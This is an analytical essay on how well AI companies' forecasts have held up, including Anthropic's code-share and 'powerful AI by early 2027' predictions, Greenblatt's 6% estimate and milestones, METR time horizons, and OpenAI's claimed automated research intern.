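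The other part of the prediction, that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by March 2026, cannot be proved wrong because it says only that this could happen. But even at the company that makes the AI, the share of code written by AI in May was over 80%, which is some way short of "essentially all".

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to its effect on jobs, which was the question Amodei had been answering. For example, programmers at two firms might each have written 1,000 lines a week before AI. At the first firm, AI now writes 900 of those lines and the programmer writes 100. At the second, the programmer still writes 1,000 lines and AI adds 9,000 that nobody would have paid for before. AI writes 90% of the code at both firms, but it has replaced human typing only at the first.

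Anthropic's figures don't show which of these firms it resembles more. It reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the 2026 code, the engineer would have personally written 1.6 times as much per day as in 2024. The engineer would have written less than in 2024 only if Claude wrote more than 87.5%. This calculation treats the typical engineer as representative of the whole company, which may be wrong. Some Anthropic employees say they have stopped writing code altogether. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

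Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. He therefore wanted predictions about something closer to what people care about, such as which engineering tasks AI can do alone. Amodei's next prediction was closer to this. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune, he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. Throwaway scripts are much less likely to satisfy this prediction, though people could still argue over "might" and "most or all".

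### From "could" to "expect"

Anthropic's prediction about powerful AI became more definite as the company repeated it. Redwood Research published Greenblatt's analysis of the prediction in November 2025, and in a footnote Greenblatt traces the wording to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The table also includes what Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Date | Where | What Amodei or Anthropic wrote or said |
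|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | It "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer |
| 6 March 2025 | Formal submission to the White House | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| 6 March 2025 | Introduction to the same submission | It "will be built during this Administration" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's web page about the submission | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
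| 10 March 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | Two, three or maybe four years, with 70 or 80% confidence |

The web page attributes its claim to the essay, but the essay doesn't make that claim. The web page changes the essay's "could" to "expect", presents the earliest plausible date as the expected one, and omits the warning that it might take much longer. It also allows only for early 2027, while the formal submission (Anthropic, 2025) allowed for the whole year. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, AI systems dropped hedges almost as soon as they began passing a text along, and Anthropic dropped them in a single step when it summarized its own submission.

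The versions imply different probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance by March 2029 might give it a 30% chance by early 2027, and could honestly write that it "could" happen by then. "We expect" suggests a chance above 50%. The current American administration ends in January 2029, so "will be built during this Administration" fits "could" better than "we expect".

Readers have mostly judged the strongest version. Taylor's review uses the web page's wording in its list of predictions to check in 2027. This is fair to the extent that a company is responsible for what it publishes, and Anthropic still had the sentence on its website in late November 2026. Greenblatt also notes that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like this remained the company's view. But the interview, where Amodei gave a number for his confidence, is probably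 better evidence of what he believes.

### How Greenblatt made "powerful AI" checkable

Anthropic defined powerful AI as AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a person can, work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and control equipment such as robots and laboratory instruments. In his essay, Amodei also wrote that the computers used to train such an AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

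All of this is hard to check, because people can argue indefinitely about whether a machine is as clever as a Nobel prize winner. Greenblatt therefore asked what work such an AI could do, and concluded that it could do virtually all AI research without human help, at least as fast as people do. In most other scientific fields, it could do virtually all the research that a given company's staff can do remotely. It could also do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

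He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, or at most the first half, so he would judge the prediction false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these three things by the start of July 2027. He chose AI research as the main test because AI companies will automate it as soon as they can, and their employees will know whether they have succeeded. The prediction gave no probability, so he assumed about 50%.

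Readers still had to wait until the middle of 2027, so Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen before then. He borrowed the sequence of events from AI 2027, in which AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He judged that the world in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. Anthropic's date left only 17 months, so he shortened every interval in the scenario to about 60% of its length.

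| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do at the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Half of tasks that take an engineer about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given in the written timeline | Virtually all research engineering |
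| February 2027 | Not given in the written timeline | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Not given in the written timeline | Powerful AI |

Anthropic has not endorsed these milestones. Greenblatt assumed fairly smooth progress, so a company that expected a sudden breakthrough could reject them. He also invited corrections to his reading of the prediction. Still, unlike the prediction's original wording, the milestones let readers test a claim about 2027 during 2026.

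### Why he put it at 6%

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because of the trend in METR's time horizons. When he wrote, the trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and 3-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR's tasks are tidier than most work inside an AI company, so he halved the horizons to estimate how AI would do there. By that estimate, AI would manage about a day's work by December 2026, but his reconstruction of Anthropic's view required it to do virtually all research engineering that month.

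Greenblatt considered several ways AI might progress faster than the trend, the most important being that AI might speed up its own development. He argued that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, since progress also depends on other things. A breakthrough could also push progress above the trend, but he thought breakthroughs this large occur about once a decade. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the 16 months to March 2027 is about 12%. It would also have to be big enough and come early enough, so his 6% estimate is consistent with that rate.

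Greenblatt was more sympathetic to an objection based on recent progress. Eighteen months earlier, AI could hardly work on software by itself, and now it was decent at many kinds of software work. Someone who thought the time-horizon trend was too short to trust might reasonably expect AI to automate the rest in another eighteen months. This made Greenblatt less certain, but he still expected problems near the end, because AI that beats a decent engineer may not beat the best one, and a few missing skills can prevent full automation for a long time. Even if AI had automated all engineering by the end of 2026, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not.

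### What happened to the milestones

On METR's measure, AI progressed faster in 2026 than Greenblatt expected. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at "at least" 16 hours. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours in early 2026. Both results met his end-of-year forecast many months early. If one halves the 50% horizons, as he did, AI could do 6 to 8 hours of an engineer's work by the spring, which is close to the March milestone in the timeline he considered very unlikely.

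Anthropic's reports about its own staff were even more favourable. In March 2026, the company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, compared with a milestone of 1.8 times. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People can rarely estimate reliably how they would have done without a tool, and those who produce four times as much are not necessarily four times as useful.

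The later milestones look much further off. Anthropic's earlier expectation seemed to require that AI could do most two-week tasks by June 2026. That month, the company wrote that if the trend held, AI might manage tasks that take a person days by the end of the year and tasks that take weeks in 2027, well behind that schedule. It also reported that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on. Powerful AI would also have to design tests for AI, and METR's staff had found none of the models' designs useful.

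METR's horizons may also be too long even after halving. The 50% horizon estimated earlier for OpenAI's own research tasks was about 2 hours 15 minutes. That is about a seventh of the 16 hours METR measured for a model from early in the year, though the tasks and the companies differ. Readers who trust METR's tasks will think AI was nearly on Anthropic's schedule for a few months, while those who trust OpenAI's internal figures will think it never came close.

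Greenblatt wrote in advance how much evidence of fast AI progress would change his forecast. If engineers were three times as fast in June 2026 and AI usually completed tasks of several weeks, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%. The first condition may have been met at Anthropic, but there is little evidence for the second. By his rule, the prediction has a low chance even on a favourable reading of 2026.

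In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is modest for a forecast made a decade ahead, but two years would be as long as the whole period covered by a forecast made in March 2025 about early 2027.

If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, that will count against Anthropic, but less than many people may think. A reader who now considers Anthropic's 50% forecast and Greenblatt's 6% equally likely to be right should lower the chance that Anthropic's was right to 35% if powerful AI doesn't arrive, and raise it to 89% if it does. Greenblatt makes a similar point, and says that after a failed prediction it matters most that the people who made it admit the failure and change their views.

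### OpenAI's automated research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called these internal goals and said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". He said the company was sharing them to be open about its planning, but a plan is not a reason to think that the date is right. Redwood Research notes in its analysis that it is unclear to what extent the 2028 date is a prediction rather than just an ambition.

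Readers should judge a missed goal differently from a missed forecast. A company that sets a goal it has a 30% chance of reaching, to motivate its staff, has done nothing wrong if it fails, but if it forecasts the same date, it has probably made a bad forecast. By calling the dates goals, OpenAI could get much of the attention a forecast attracts with less risk to its reputation.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

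Outsiders could at least compare this definition with the figures OpenAI published. The curve fitted earlier to its agents' October results gives a success rate of about 18% for a task of three working days. This is a rough estimate, and the well-defined tasks in OpenAI's definition may be easier than average. The technology news site Help Net Security also reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

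Whether this amounts to a research intern depends on what people expect of interns. Human interns need supervision and often fail, so OpenAI can defend its claim if "can do" means "sometimes does, with help", but its figures count against the claim if the phrase means "usually does alone". Ramez Naam used a standard that few human interns would fail when he calculated that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. He and OpenAI could therefore disagree about the milestone even if they agreed on all the numbers.

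Outsiders could not check the numbers. OpenAI chose the tasks, estimated how long they would take a person and decided what counted as success. It could have made the claim much easier to judge by publishing a pass mark in 2025, such as success on half of a fixed set of three-day tasks without help, and letting an outside group such as METR grade the results. Anthropic's figures have a similar weakness. Its report gives Claude a 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, but another copy of Claude graded the sessions.

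### What developers gain and what they see

People who distrust developers' forecasts point out that developers need investors, customers and staff, who are easier to attract if they believe AI is about to transform the economy. Greenblatt thinks Amodei had an incentive to call the code prediction true because doing so made him look right and made AI progress look fast. People who take the forecasts seriously reply that developers work with systems the public hasn't seen. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview before its release.

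Both arguments are correct, but neither settles how much to believe, because a source with a stake in the prediction can be well informed and still exaggerate. To tell which argument matters more, readers need cases where the two lead to different expectations.

Either sincere concern or commercial interest could explain Anthropic's warnings about AI. In June 2026, the company published its evidence that AI was speeding up AI development and urged an industry-wide pause, which seems an odd way to excite investors. But Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was then valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public, and a warning that a product may soon improve itself also advertises the product. In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and called for binding regulation like that for cars, aircraft and drugs. Such regulation would cost Anthropic money, but it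 could cost smaller rivals more.

The host of Amodei's 2025 interview asked him whether Anthropic's talk of a mission was just marketing. He answered by pointing to sacrifices the company had made. It had delayed the release of its first model by about six months, before ChatGPT came out, and had funded research into how AI models work for years before this had any commercial value. These actions are better evidence of his sincerity than words are, but they don't show whether his predicted dates, such as 2027, are right.

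The code prediction is a better test of whether private knowledge helps, because Amodei was better placed than almost anyone to know how much of Anthropic's code AI wrote. If Greenblatt's estimate of 50% is right, Amodei was wrong about his own company even after the predicted date had passed. Greenblatt suspects that Amodei had only a vague sense of the number and described it in a flattering way, in which case his access to the information didn't help much.

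Greenblatt trusts Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, more than what Amodei says in interviews. More people check a system card before it comes out, and an error in it would be more embarrassing. He asked the company to publish the share of its code written by AI with similar care. *When AI builds itself* partly met this request eight months later, and its figure was lower than the one Amodei had claimed in October 2025.

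Private knowledge should also help less with longer-range forecasts. Seeing a model a few months before the public helps a developer predict what AI will do in the next few months. But most of the models that matter for a two-year forecast do not exist yet, so developers have to extrapolate too. AI 2027 allowed only about a month for the companies' head start.

### How other forecasters have done

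If incentives were the main cause of bold forecasts, developers would overestimate progress more than people with nothing to sell. Taylor's review offers a rough test. She graded twelve predictions about 2025 and judged that nine overestimated AI progress. Two of the nine came from the heads of AI companies, Amodei and Elon Musk, who had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human. But at least five came from people who didn't run AI companies, including one who thought a new AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

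This suggests that people overestimate near-term progress even without money at stake, though the sample is small and unrepresentative. Taylor notes that people who make striking predictions about the coming year tend to expect a lot from AI. Someone who expects an ordinary year has little reason to announce it. In her own graded prediction, however, Taylor underestimated what AI could do with a simple word puzzle.

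Forecasters who answer a fixed list of questions avoid part of this problem, and many have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the date experts predicted for an AI gold medal in mathematics was five years too late, and the superforecasters' date was ten years too late. Greenblatt's forecast of METR's time horizons was also too low.

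The forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence answered a survey in December 2024 about AI in 2025, and later found that the predictions had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. An investor and a programmer who both read "AI will progress quickly" may therefore need to correct it in different ways.

The two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the experts on the institute's panel underestimated test scores, while many of the failed predictions in Taylor's review were about jobs, AGI or the share of the world's code written by AI. AI's test scores can exceed forecasts without leading to finished work as quickly as people expected. Evidence that experts have been too cautious about benchmarks therefore does not justify moving every timeline earlier by the same amount.

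Older predictions give no reason to defer to experts on distant dates. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and the most common was that it was 15 to 25 years away. These predictions are little evidence of whether a company can predict what its next model will do, because they were made when nobody had a system close to human level or years of measurements to extrapolate.

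One earlier prediction is a weak basis for adjusting Anthropic's forecasts. The company expected AI to be writing 90% of code within six months, and this had apparently not happened after fourteen. If a reader stretches the 24 months from March 2025 to early 2027 in the same proportion, the forecast date moves to late 2029. However, the earlier prediction was about a different subject, and a single miss can't show whether the company is always too early or was unlucky once.

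Developers could provide a better record by making more predictions that can be checked within a year, but Greenblatt worries that criticism like his will discourage them. Amodei received an F and years of follow-up articles for his 90% prediction, which had a number and a date. His claim that AI "may" write essentially all code could be checked six months later and did him very little harm. Greenblatt therefore promised to praise executives who make specific short-term predictions, and asked Anthropic to say what it expected AI to be able to do at the start and middle of 2026. He knew of no such predictions from the company when he wrote.
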